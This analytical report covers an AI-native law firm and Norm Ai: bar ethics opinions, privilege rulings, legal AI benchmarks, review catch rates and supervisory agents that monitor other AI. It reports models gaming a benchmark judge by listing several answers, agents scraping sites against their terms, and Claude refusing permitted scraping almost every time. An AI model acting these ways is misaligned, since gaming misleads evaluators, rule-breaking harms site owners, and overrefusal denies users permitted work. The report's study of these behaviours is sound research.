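New York judges have considered the responsibility of law firms as well as individual lawyers. The New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage* describes *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, a case over an alleged house collapse that also involved faulty citations. The judge explained the duties of supervising attorneys and law firms but decided that the lapses did not warrant a disciplinary investigation. Similar lapses at Norm Law would be hard for a judge to catch because the firm mostly works on deals, where no judge reads the documents unless a dispute follows.

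### What the professional rules require

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applied the existing rules on competence, supervision and confidentiality to generative AI. To meet the duty of competence, a lawyer must understand reasonably well what a particular tool can and can't do and check its output as thoroughly as the tool and task require. The lawyer may not leave matters of professional judgement to the tool alone.

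Under the opinion, a lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate need not necessarily read every contract in a larger set. This supports Nay's argument that attorneys can use measurements to decide what to recheck. However, if an attorney checks 60 randomly chosen contracts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5% at the 95% confidence level, or 50 faulty summaries in a set of 1,000. Checking 300 contracts and finding no errors would lower that limit to about 1%, or ten summaries.

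Opinion 512 also covers fees. If AI makes a task much faster, charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable. Norm Law often starts from clients' past fees when setting its fixed prices, so it needs to be able to justify those prices when its agents do most of the work.

State bars have since extended this guidance to agents. California replaced its 2023 guidance with a version that covers agentic AI, according to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* says that AI creates no new ethical duties and lawyers remain fully responsible for the work. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) notes that this opinion also covers agentic tools.

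Oregon's Formal Opinion 2026-208, on AI agents that deal with prospective clients, is more specific about supervision. It applies Rule 5.3, on supervising nonlawyers, to the company that provides the agent instead of treating the agent itself as an assistant, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026).

If New York took the same view, Norm Law's partners would have to supervise Norm Ai. They would need to know how it tests the agents, who can see client documents and what happens after an update. This could be awkward because Norm Ai designed the firm's process for supervising agents. But the partners have an advantage over most buyers of legal software because they help build the agents and can question the engineers, who work in the same office.

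These rules still leave much to judgement. An ABA task force has found that the move from simple chat tools to agents raises difficult questions about supervision, according to Bloomberg Law's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability*. An attorney who prompts a chatbot sees each answer before asking for the next, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone reviews its work, so the attorney has to decide in advance where it should stop for a check.

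### Can one client's work improve another client's agents?

Norm Ai promises on its website that "every matter benefits from what came before it." The surrounding text is about a client's own standards, so the promise may cover only earlier matters for the same client. If it covers earlier matters for all clients, Norm Law needs to control carefully what passes from one client to the next.

New York's Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers from revealing a client's confidential information without consent, or using it to the client's disadvantage or for the benefit of a third party such as Norm Ai. The rule does not ordinarily treat a lawyer's legal knowledge, or facts generally known in the trade, as confidential. The examples in the table apply this distinction to agents.

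| What the firm learns | Example | May it go into other clients' agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | How SEC staff interpret the marketing rule | Yes |
| Common practice | How long private funds usually last | Yes |
| A general technique | Checking whether two definitions contradict each other | Probably, if it reveals nothing about the client |
| A client's position | The seller will cut its price to close before the end of the year | Only with the client's informed consent |

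The difficult cases are corrections that are partly technique and partly a client's position. Suppose an attorney who worked on several Blackstone sales corrects an agent so that it expects a certain discount, and a legal engineer adds the correction to the base that all clients share. The agent could then advise the pension fund to ask for that discount without mentioning Blackstone. Removing the client's name would not solve the problem, especially while only a few clients use the agent.

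Opinion 512 warned that a tool that learns from its inputs could reveal one client's information to lawyers working for another client, even inside the same firm. Lawyers must get the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

Norm Ai separates a shared base from a layer for each client, which is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it only works if engineers put each correction in the right place. The company's *Privacy Policy* promises notice before it uses personal data for materially different purposes. A seller's lowest acceptable price usually isn't personal data, so a client's contract needs to include a separate promise about its deals.

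### Is material given to an AI agent privileged?

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold from an opponent confidential communications with a lawyer that were made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that someone prepares because they expect litigation. In 2026, several US courts considered how using AI affects these protections.

Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, and Judge Rakoff ruled that the government could read them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties. Heppner had also acted without his lawyers' direction, so the work-product doctrine did not protect the documents either.

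Norm Law's usual practice differs on each of these points. Its clients communicate with attorneys, the attorneys direct the agents, and a contract can require Norm Ai and its suppliers to keep the information confidential. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have counted as a lawyer's agent covered by the privilege. Courts already treat some accountants this way when they help a lawyer advise a client. Rakoff's remark favours the law firm's model, but it was not part of the decision, so it does not bind other judges.

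In-house teams that use Norm Ai's software without a law firm have a weaker claim to attorney-client privilege, particularly if employees who aren't lawyers question the agents directly. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the ruling's reasoning applies to some business services of this kind, and suggests having the company's lawyers oversee their use. Rakoff gave weight to Claude's statement that it could not provide formal legal advice, and Norm Ai's website carries a similar notice. However, Baker Botts' *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged* notes that the court did not consider business contracts that guarantee confidentiality.

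Four civil courts were more protective. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes decisions from Michigan, Colorado, Texas and New York that treated AI-assisted preparation for a lawsuit as work product. The Texas court held that a litigant loses this protection only by disclosing material to an opponent or making such disclosure substantially more likely. In the New York case, *Assini v. Hayward*, the judge also blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a man's entire ChatGPT account.

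These rulings help Norm Law less than they help a firm with a disputes practice, because the parties to most deals don't expect litigation. For ordinary deal work, Norm Law has to rely on attorney-client privilege, which Rakoff was strict about. *Assini* is still useful to Norm Law's clients, since an opponent might try to get their records directly from Norm Ai.

Privilege also does not determine what the firm may do with another party's documents. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a court order required written safeguards before either side submitted confidential files to an AI tool. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, gave an AI agent access to a folder of Airbnb's files on his own computer and argued that he had uploaded nothing. On 2 December 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says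 an AI agent's folder access was submission*).

Tillman also admitted that he could not certify what the AI provider kept in its backups. Norm Law could face the same difficulty in a merger, where a buyer usually signs a confidentiality agreement before it sees the seller's documents and may have to delete them if the deal fails. To keep that promise, the firm would need matching commitments from Norm Ai and whichever company runs the underlying language model. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the Colorado court similarly barred confidential material from consumer AI tools unless the provider's contract prohibited training on the material or disclosing it.

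## How reliable is AI at legal work?

Three measurements would show whether Norm Law's model works: how often its AI agents are right on real matters, how many of their mistakes the supervising attorneys catch, and what the work costs, including the attorneys' time. Each figure would need to be compared with an ordinary law firm's, because human lawyers make mistakes too. Norm Ai and Norm Law have published none of these figures, and no outsider appears to have published a test of Norm Ai's agents.

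The available evidence, which comes from systems other than Norm Ai's, suggests that the best language models now get most points in a legal task right but often miss at least one when the task is long. How much these errors matter for Norm Law depends mainly on how well its attorneys review the work.

Norm Ai's *Building the frontier of Agentic Law* reports how consistently each of eight models from other companies reached the same conclusion on a legal question. The results ranged from 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Norm Ai concluded that such models were not yet ready for high-stakes legal work. Newer models have since replaced all eight. A model can also score well on this test by giving the same wrong answer every time. Norm Ai sells a system built on such models, so it benefits if customers think the models alone are inadequate.

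Norm Ai's *The Legal AGI Lab* describes work on benchmarks with Norm Law's partners and on a "Legal Turing Test". Part of that test is whether legal professionals can tell an agent's work from a human expert's. An agent could pass this part with work that reads like an expert's but contains mistakes. The lab's publication list, *Benchmarking*, contains academic papers on language models and law but no test of the company's own product.

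Other legal AI products are also hard for outsiders to judge. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* attributes this to the variety of institutions involved, including developers, law firms, academics and public oversight bodies. An academic who wants to run an independent test needs access to the product from the developer and to real, confidential documents from the law firm.

### Experiments with law students

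The best evidence on how AI affects a lawyer's work comes from randomised trials, in which participants are randomly chosen to use AI. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, co-wrote three such studies.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 60 law students, who each drafted a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a client memo. AI improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly. It made them between 12% and 32% faster, depending on the task, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*.

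The second trial found much larger benefits. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) covered a draft that March, and a journal published the study the next year. The trial had 127 participants, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. They worked on six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with none. One tool was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, which searches a legal database and gives the model the sources it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

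*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vincent AI and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the work. Both tools also raised productivity, which combines quality with speed, by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. A gain of 100% could mean the same quality in half the time. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that Vincent AI produced about as many invented facts or sources as students working without AI, while o1-preview added new ones. Two law firms and two law schools paid for the trial, and the AI companies provided free access but no money.

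The newest trial, from April 2026, also looked at whether AI weakens a lawyer's own understanding. About 100 second- and third-year students worked on an unfamiliar problem in property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes its four stages:

- **Synthesis (75 minutes):** students summarised a legal rule from five sources, and half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
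- **Comprehension (10 minutes):** everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
- **Application (60 minutes):** everyone wrote a memo applying the rule to a client's problem, again without AI.
- **Revision (20 minutes):** everyone used AI to revise that memo.

The students who used AI in the first stage finished sooner and wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The researchers had predicted that these students would understand the rule less well, but they did better on the later memo, which everyone had to write without AI. In the revision stage, weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse.

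These trials support the claim that a lawyer with AI can do better work in less time. They probably understate the help available now, because all the models tested are old. But they are weaker evidence about Norm Law, partly because the participants were students. In the newest trial, the strongest writers gained least from AI revision, so partners with decades of experience may gain less in quality. The students also directed the AI themselves, step by step. At Norm Law, an agent often finishes a first pass before an attorney looks at it, and none of the trials tested that arrangement.

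### Tests of legal research

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published its first legal benchmark report in February 2025. A benchmark gives every AI system the same tasks and scores the answers. The report covered four products and seven tasks, including summarising documents and marking up contracts, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). LexisNexis withdrew its product from the sections covered in the report. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw products before publication, so the published scores are probably higher than those of the market as a whole.

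Vals AI's follow-up in October, *VLAIR* (2025), compared four AI products with practising lawyers on 200 questions about US law. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity for 10%.

This is good evidence that AI had reached the level of ordinary lawyers on self-contained research questions, but not that it was better at everything. The lawyers, who could not use generative AI, beat the AI products on four of the ten types of question. They also wrote shorter answers, which may have lost marks for leaving out points that a client would not have cared about. Scores were an average of 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

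Vals AI now runs a harder, more strictly graded test, *Legal Research Bench* (2026). Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the elements, nine on average, that each correct answer must contain. Another language model checks each answer against the list, and an answer that misses a single element scores zero.

One sample question concerns a Virginia haulage company that leased two refrigerated trailers, which broke down after four months. The manufacturer then went bankrupt, and the company wants to stop paying the lessor. It must keep paying, because this type of lease requires payment even if the trailers fail. A good answer has to recognise the type of lease, find the relevant sections of Virginia's commercial code and explain why the lessor isn't responsible for the defects. Under all-or-nothing grading, an answer can reach the right conclusion and still fail because it misses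 another requirement.

On 5 November 2026, the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 55.8% of the questions. Three others tied at 55.3%, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The scores imply that the test has 208 questions, so the leader passed one more than each of them. If errors were independent, a model would have to get roughly 94% of the elements right to pass 55.8% of questions with about nine elements each.

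The models averaged 39.9% on administrative and regulatory law and 30.7% on business and commercial law, which is consistent with compliance being easier to automate than work on deals. Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile conflicting authorities than on the other questions.

### Tests of agents on corporate work

Corporate lawyers do more than answer research questions, and APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the expert-recruitment company Mercor, comes closer to testing the rest of their work. Professionals in law, banking and consulting built it by acting out client projects for five to ten days, creating the emails, contracts and spreadsheets that such projects generate. Each task requires an AI agent to find the information it needs in these files. The law projects contain 161 files on average, and the experts estimated that a typical law task would take a professional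 2.4 hours.

Experienced lawyers write the grading criteria, and a language model marks each one as met or not met. One task described in Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* is to find the maximum liability of each of two companies after a shipping accident. The three criteria are the exact figure for each company and the conclusion that the two figures are equal. An agent that gets only one figure right earns partial credit on one measure but fails the task on the main measure. In the original tests, human experts checked 747 of the grading model's marks and agreed with 98.5% of them.

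Scores have risen quickly. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the best model completed 24.0% of all the tasks and 25.9% of those in corporate law. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since completed 73.4% of corporate-law tasks at the first attempt, in a test with the same number of them (160). Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% across the three professions.

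Part of the rise came from changes to the test. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that states its tasks more clearly, which raised scores overall. The new version also gives no credit for offering several answers to a question that has only one. Mercor discovered in July 2026 that some models were raising their scores this way, because the judge only checked whether the right answer appeared. Bennett and colleagues also ran each task four times. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model, succeeded all four times on only 56.3% of the tasks. A law firm therefore can't assume that an agent that handled one matter well will do equally well on the next similar one.

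Results are much less favourable on a benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. Agents must search a client's files and produce a finished product, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. A task counts as completed only if the agent meets every criterion (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). On 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), completing 27.1% of 120 unpublished tasks. Mercor ran the benchmark separately and got 27.4% for the same model.

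The table shows how some current models did on the three tests. A dash means the leaderboard lists no score. Mercor doesn't label the metric for the APEX-Agents figures, but it is probably the share of tasks completed, which Mercor uses to rank models.

| Model | Legal Research Bench | APEX-Agents, three professions | Harvey's benchmark, run by Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.8% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
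| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | 84.2% | 17.5% |
| Hy4 | 41.3% | 77.6% | 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 80.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 16.3% |

The number of criteria per task could explain most of the difference between the last two columns, although the two tests also demand different work. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria in Harvey's benchmark, including about 97% in mergers and real estate, two of Norm Law's fields. If errors were independent, a model with that 96.3% rate would meet every criterion on about 83% of tasks with five criteria but only 27% of tasks with 35. The law tasks in the original APEX-Agents averaged between four and five criteria.

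With all-or-nothing scoring, a single faulty criterion can also make a whole task impossible to pass. Harvey recently removed 17 such criteria, which no answer could satisfy, and any that remain would still be lowering scores. A missed criterion isn't always serious, and an attorney could often fix it in a few minutes, but the attorney has to notice it first. With 35 criteria and a 96.3% success rate, an average document would have one or two gaps, and nothing in it would show where they were.

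Claude Fable 5.2's scores of 80.1% and 5.0% show how much the choice of model and task matters. A buyer who knows only that an agent uses a leading model knows little about how well it does a particular job. Norm Ai's agents could do better than these scores suggest, because they work on narrower tasks with guidance from lawyers and each client's own standards. Mercor also lists a contract negotiation test, RedlineBench, which is closer to Norm Law's work on deals. The top score is 49.5%, but the test covers only three negotiations, all over service contracts.

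Running the AI costs very little. In Harvey's benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon took 29 minutes and cost $10.55 per task, and Muse Ember scored 25.0% for 12 cents. If an attorney's hour costs the firm $300, as in the earlier pricing example, one hour of review costs 28 times as much as running Gemini 4 Argon on one task. Norm Law's savings therefore depend much more on how long its attorneys spend reviewing than on what it pays for AI.

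### Invented citations

Language models can make up court cases that sound real, a type of error called a hallucination. Legal publishers responded with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tools, and some advertised them as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), a Stanford study, tested that claim and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These rates include answers that misstated the law or cited a real source that didn't support the point, so the rate for invented cases alone was lower.

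These figures describe products from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Later tests had better results. Vincent AI added no hallucinations in its trial, and specialised legal products averaged 80% for accuracy in the 2025 Vals AI report. Neither repeated the Stanford test, so they don't provide an updated rate. In the newest research benchmark, Vals AI found that models often pass most of the checks but miss one or two required elements. A missing element is harder to find than an invented case, which anyone with access to a legal database can look up.

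Invented citations still reach the courts in large numbers. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with them. According to Vaquill (2026), it contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. A year earlier, Vals AI put the number of reported cases worldwide at over 370.

Nobody knows how many court documents lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so this count can't be turned into an error rate. If the total were one million, 2,184 cases would be about 0.2% of it, and if it were ten million, about 0.02%. The count also misses every invented citation that nobody noticed. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. The sixfold rise over a year could reflect wider use of AI, more watchful judges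 or more thorough collection, even if the tools improved.

The consequences of false citations vary. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite false citations because they are right on the merits. UNC Law Library notes a new state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

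The database has little direct bearing on Norm Law, because contracts and fund documents cite few cases. But it shows that many people submit AI's work without checking it, even when checking would take minutes and the penalty is public.

### How many errors human review can catch

The revision stage of the 2026 trial is the closest these experiments come to testing supervision. The students knew the problem well, having just spent an hour writing their memos, yet some of the strongest writers accepted changes that made their work worse. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with Schwarcz, suggests fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI as causes. The twenty-minute limit was tight, but an attorney closing a deal at midnight may have no more time than that.

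A language model's mistakes are harder to spot because its wrong paragraphs read as smoothly as its right ones, without the clumsy writing that would prompt a reader to be careful. Vals AI gives no partial credit, partly because an answer can seem sound while leaving out a critical point.

A firm can organise review in ways that reduce overreliance on AI. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier research on one method, "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves before they accept an AI's suggestion. A partner at Norm Law could, for instance, list the main risks in a deal before opening the agent's list, though this would take extra time.

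Suppose agents prepare 1,000 documents and 3% of them, or 30, contain a serious error. If the reviewing attorneys catch 80% of the faulty documents, they correct 24 and send the other six to clients. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of review, and the table shows the results for other rates.

| Documents with a serious error | Left if reviewers catch 50% | Left if they catch 80% | Left if they catch 95% |
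|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in 1,000 | 15 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Better agents reduce the number of errors that reach clients only if the attorneys checking the work stay careful. If the share of documents with errors fell from 3% to 1%, but attorneys who rarely saw a mistake relaxed and caught 40% of the faulty documents instead of 80%, six faulty documents per 1,000 would still reach clients, the same number as before.

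The errors attorneys miss would also differ from the ones they catch. Suppose 20 of the 30 errors are visible mistakes, such as a wrong date, and ten are missing clauses. Attorneys who catch 90% of the visible mistakes and 60% of the omissions catch 80% overall. But four of the six remaining errors are missing clauses, which may go unnoticed until a later dispute.

Careful review at 15 minutes per document would take the attorneys 250 hours and cost the firm $75,000 at $300 an hour, or $3,125 for each error caught. That is worth paying if a typical error would cost the client $1 million, but not if it would cost $1,000. A firm could reasonably review fund agreements line by line and check only a sample of routine notices. It could also have a second agent check the first, although two agents built on the same model may miss the same errors.

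Norm Law could not calculate its attorneys' catch rate from records of their corrections, because those records leave out the errors that nobody found. The firm could measure the rate by planting known errors in test documents without telling the reviewers which ones. If the reviewers found 40 out of 50, the estimated rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. In the example, that range would mean between three and ten faulty documents rather than six. Planting the same errors in drafts by human associates would show whether attorneys are worse at spotting an agent's mistakes than a colleague's.

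## Can agents that encode the law supervise other AI agents?

Norm Ai's supervisory agents, which the Series C will partly fund, are meant to check AI output that people can't review in full, such as every message a bank's chatbot sends. Experiments suggest that an AI agent with clear responsibility for safety can improve how other agents behave, but that ordinary review by another agent often fails. Norm Ai has published no test results for its own supervisory agents.

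### What a supervisory agent checks and when it steps in

Norm Ai's *Supervisory AI* describes a product that compares each output of a company's AI with the relevant laws and the company's own policies. It covers chatbots, internal assistants and agents that exchange data with other agents. It can check a message before it goes out or review it afterwards, and it has four possible responses:

- **Halt:** stop an interaction that would break a rule.
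- **Modify:** change the output so that it complies.
- **Enrich:** add a disclosure that is missing.
- **Verify:** confirm the output against regulatory sources and record the result.

Each check also produces a reason, a citation to the rule and a record for later audits.

Suppose a bank's AI customer-service agent is allowed to explain investments but not recommend them. A customer writes that she is 60, has $50,000 in savings and wants to know about the bank's bond fund. In the United States, a reply is more likely to count as a recommendation the more closely it is tailored to her circumstances and the more directly it urges her to buy. The table gives four possible draft replies. The bank is fictional, and the responses are inferred from Norm Ai's description of its product, not recorded from the product itself.

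| Draft reply | Plausible response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| "A bond fund lends to governments and companies, and its value can fall." | Verify and send | Supervisory agent |
| "The fund returned 6% last year." | Add the required disclosures about performance | Supervisory agent |
| "At 60, you should move your $50,000 into the fund." | Halt, or offer general information and a call with an adviser | Supervisory agent; compliance staff can review it later |
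| "Many customers close to retirement choose this fund." | Hold the reply and escalate it | A person |

The reply about "many customers" is the hardest to judge because the customer could easily take it as advice, even though it never tells her what to do. Norm Ai lists "unauthorized advice" among the problems its agents detect and escalate, and compliance staff can see these cases on a dashboard. The company does not say whether a doubtful reply is held until they decide.

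An earlier design, which Norm Ai developed with Stanford's CodeX centre, was clearer about when a person decides. Ma and Hutcheson (2024), in *Supervisory AI Agents for Legal Professional Rules of Conduct*, compared supervisory agents to "intelligent alarms" for lawyers who use generative AI. Norm Ai's *A Supervisory AI Agents Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI* (2025) describes a chatbot that answers questions about one area of regulation. If a question falls outside that area, a supervisory agent sends it to a lawyer with the chatbot's answer. If the agent detects a likely attack or personal data, it ends the conversation without consulting anyone. The chatbot was a simple illustration of the idea, not a test of how well it works.

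A bank can't refer every doubtful message to a person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its agent sends 100,000 replies a day, 1,000 of which amount to improper advice. A supervisory agent that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others would stop 950 bad replies, miss 50 and flag 1,980 harmless ones. If staff spent two minutes on each of the 2,930 flags, they would need about 98 hours a day, or about 12 full-time employees. With that workload, the bank would probably let the supervisory agent handle clear cases alone and have staff review only borderline ones.

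### Nay's argument for using law to guide AI

Norm Ai presents supervisory agents as part of a solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human intentions and values. In the funding announcement, Nay called law "the most legitimate encapsulation of human values". He developed this argument before founding the company.

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) starts from the fact that nobody can list in advance what an AI system should do in every situation. The system's training covers only a small sample of the situations it will face. Legislators and contract drafters have the same problem, and the legal system has developed ways to apply their incomplete instructions to new cases.

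Nay also argues that law is a better source of values than developers' own beliefs, surveys, or the judgments of people paid to label situations as ethical or unethical. Unlike these sources, legislatures and courts offer an authoritative way to settle disagreements, and they publish the results. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who has held political power, but still considers it the most democratic record available. Norm Ai's *Building Regulatory AI Agents* similarly argues that a small group of people should not choose the values for everyone.

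The argument depends heavily on legal standards, which guide conduct where nobody has written a specific rule. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, contrasts a rule against driving faster than 60 miles per hour with a standard of driving reasonably. The rule forbids speeding even to get a dying passenger to hospital, but the standard can allow for the emergency.

Fiduciary duty is a standard that requires investment advisers, company directors and others to act in the interests of the people they serve. Nay imagines an AI adviser that takes enormous risks when told to maximise a client's retirement wealth. When it is told instead to maximise the chance of a comfortable minimum, it buys assets that look valuable but that the client can't sell without collapsing their price. Telling the adviser to act as a fiduciary could prevent both mistakes, because courts have already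 judged a great many actions by human fiduciaries.

Nay tested whether language models had learned this standard. He began with more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 divided each opinion into steps, recording the situation, what someone did and whether the court viewed that action positively or negatively. In one example, a bank's action was labeled negative because it kept members of its retirement plan in expensive mutual funds when cheaper versions offered the same service. After more filtering, just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps.

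The models then received each situation and action and predicted the court's view. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, the model before it 73%, and a smaller model from 2020 only 27%. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. The models could also answer "unsure", which was never correct, so a weak model could score below 50%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because much better models have replaced all three. They were also provisional, since paralegals had not finished checking the labels. GPT-3.5 had created those labels and then got the best score on them. Some labels in the published example seem to treat what the plaintiffs alleged as what the court believed. Even a perfect score would have shown only that a model could predict a court's opinion, not that it would act loyally when managing someone's money.

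### From guidance to legal duties

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that obey those duties. Such an agent would be loyal to its user only within the law and refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can read and reason about laws themselves, so programmers no longer have to translate the laws into computer code first, a step earlier scholars often assumed was necessary.

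O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about governments. An official who wants to break the law usually needs the help of employees, and some may refuse. AI agents that obeyed every order, which they call "AI henchmen", would remove that obstacle. Suing afterwards may not help much, because legal immunity often protects governments and their officials.

The proposal builds on the existing law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, its central premise is that human agents have their own duty to obey the law, which stops their employers from profiting by having someone else do the harm. AI agents currently have no legal duties. In July 2026, according to Norm Ai's home page, the company and Delaware proposed testing a new legal entity for AI agents, called the AIC. The AIC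 might eventually give courts something to hold responsible, but the AIC proposal is at an early stage.

O'Keefe and colleagues want law-following AI, in which the agent itself refuses illegal actions. Norm Ai's product instead uses a supervisory agent to check another agent from outside, and a bank could use both approaches.

### Is obeying the law enough?

An AI agent can cause harm without breaking any law. The bank's chatbot might lawfully promote an account with a monthly fee to someone who would be better off with a free one. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, accepts this point and describes legal compliance as a "lower bound" that other safeguards should build on. The bank could add a stricter policy of its own, and Norm Ai's agents can apply such policies. But the bank would then be choosing the values, so Nay's argument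 about democratic legitimacy would not cover that policy.

Law is also often ambiguous. Kolt and colleagues reply that so are any instructions in ordinary language, including those that AI developers write, and that lawyers at least have precedents and methods of interpretation. This is a good answer for questions that resemble earlier cases, but a court can take years to decide a new question, and a supervisory agent has to respond within seconds. In that case, the safest response may be to hold the message and ask a person.

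Laws also differ between countries. An AI system might follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers or developer are, where the user lives, or where its actions affect people. Courts have rules for choosing between legal systems, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could apply them. Choosing is manageable for a bank, which knows who regulates it, but much harder for a general-purpose assistant with users all over the world, particularly if one country requires what another forbids.

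The most serious problem is that laws can be unjust. Kolt and colleagues note that breaking the law is sometimes morally right, as in some acts of civil disobedience, and that AI systems that never resisted the law could create problems of their own. O'Keefe and colleagues partly avoid this by focusing on high-stakes uses and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent that refuses illegal orders also doesn't have to carry out every legal one. However, an agent that tested only for legality would not resist a government that changed the law before abusing its power. This is a strong objection to treating law as a complete guide for powerful AI, but it matters little when an agent is checking a bank's messages for improper investment advice.

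Nay argues that law could guide even AI that is more capable than people, because judges already rule on expert work they could not do. But judges have the help of opposing experts, and they usually rule after the harm has happened. A supervisory agent that acts before a message goes out has neither opposing experts nor time to hear them.

### Knowing a rule without following it

*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) observed in July that existing benchmarks did not systematically test whether AI agents obey the law while doing a task. Several researchers have begun to test this. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told agents built on six models to copy the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit automated copying, or "scraping". A site can state this prohibition in its terms of service or in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors.

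When the agents weren't told about the rules, five of the six almost never complied, and the sixth complied 11% of the time. Giving them links to the rules helped less than one might expect. GPT-5.2 opened the terms of service in 82.8% of cases but complied in only 14.2%. When agents gave reasons for scraping anyway, about 70% of the reasons were that robots.txt allowed it, ignoring the terms of service. Another 18.5% rested on misreading the terms as permission. The agents seem to have broken the rules mostly because they read them poorly, and less often out of open defiance.

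Compliance rose sharply when the researchers put the full text of the rules into the instructions. It reached 83.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 73.9% for GPT-5.2, but only 2.9% for Qwen3 Max. This gives some support to Norm Ai's approach, in which an agent applies specific rules to each output instead of relying on a general model's memory.

The experiment also shows that an agent can be too cautious. When told to ignore the sites' rules, Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibited it, but also 98.5% of those that did not. Human participants erred in both directions. With no mention of the rules, they agreed to scrape 48.9% of the sites that prohibited it and refused to scrape 38.9% of the others. All six models are now several generations old or close to it, so current agents may do better.

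### When AI agents check one another

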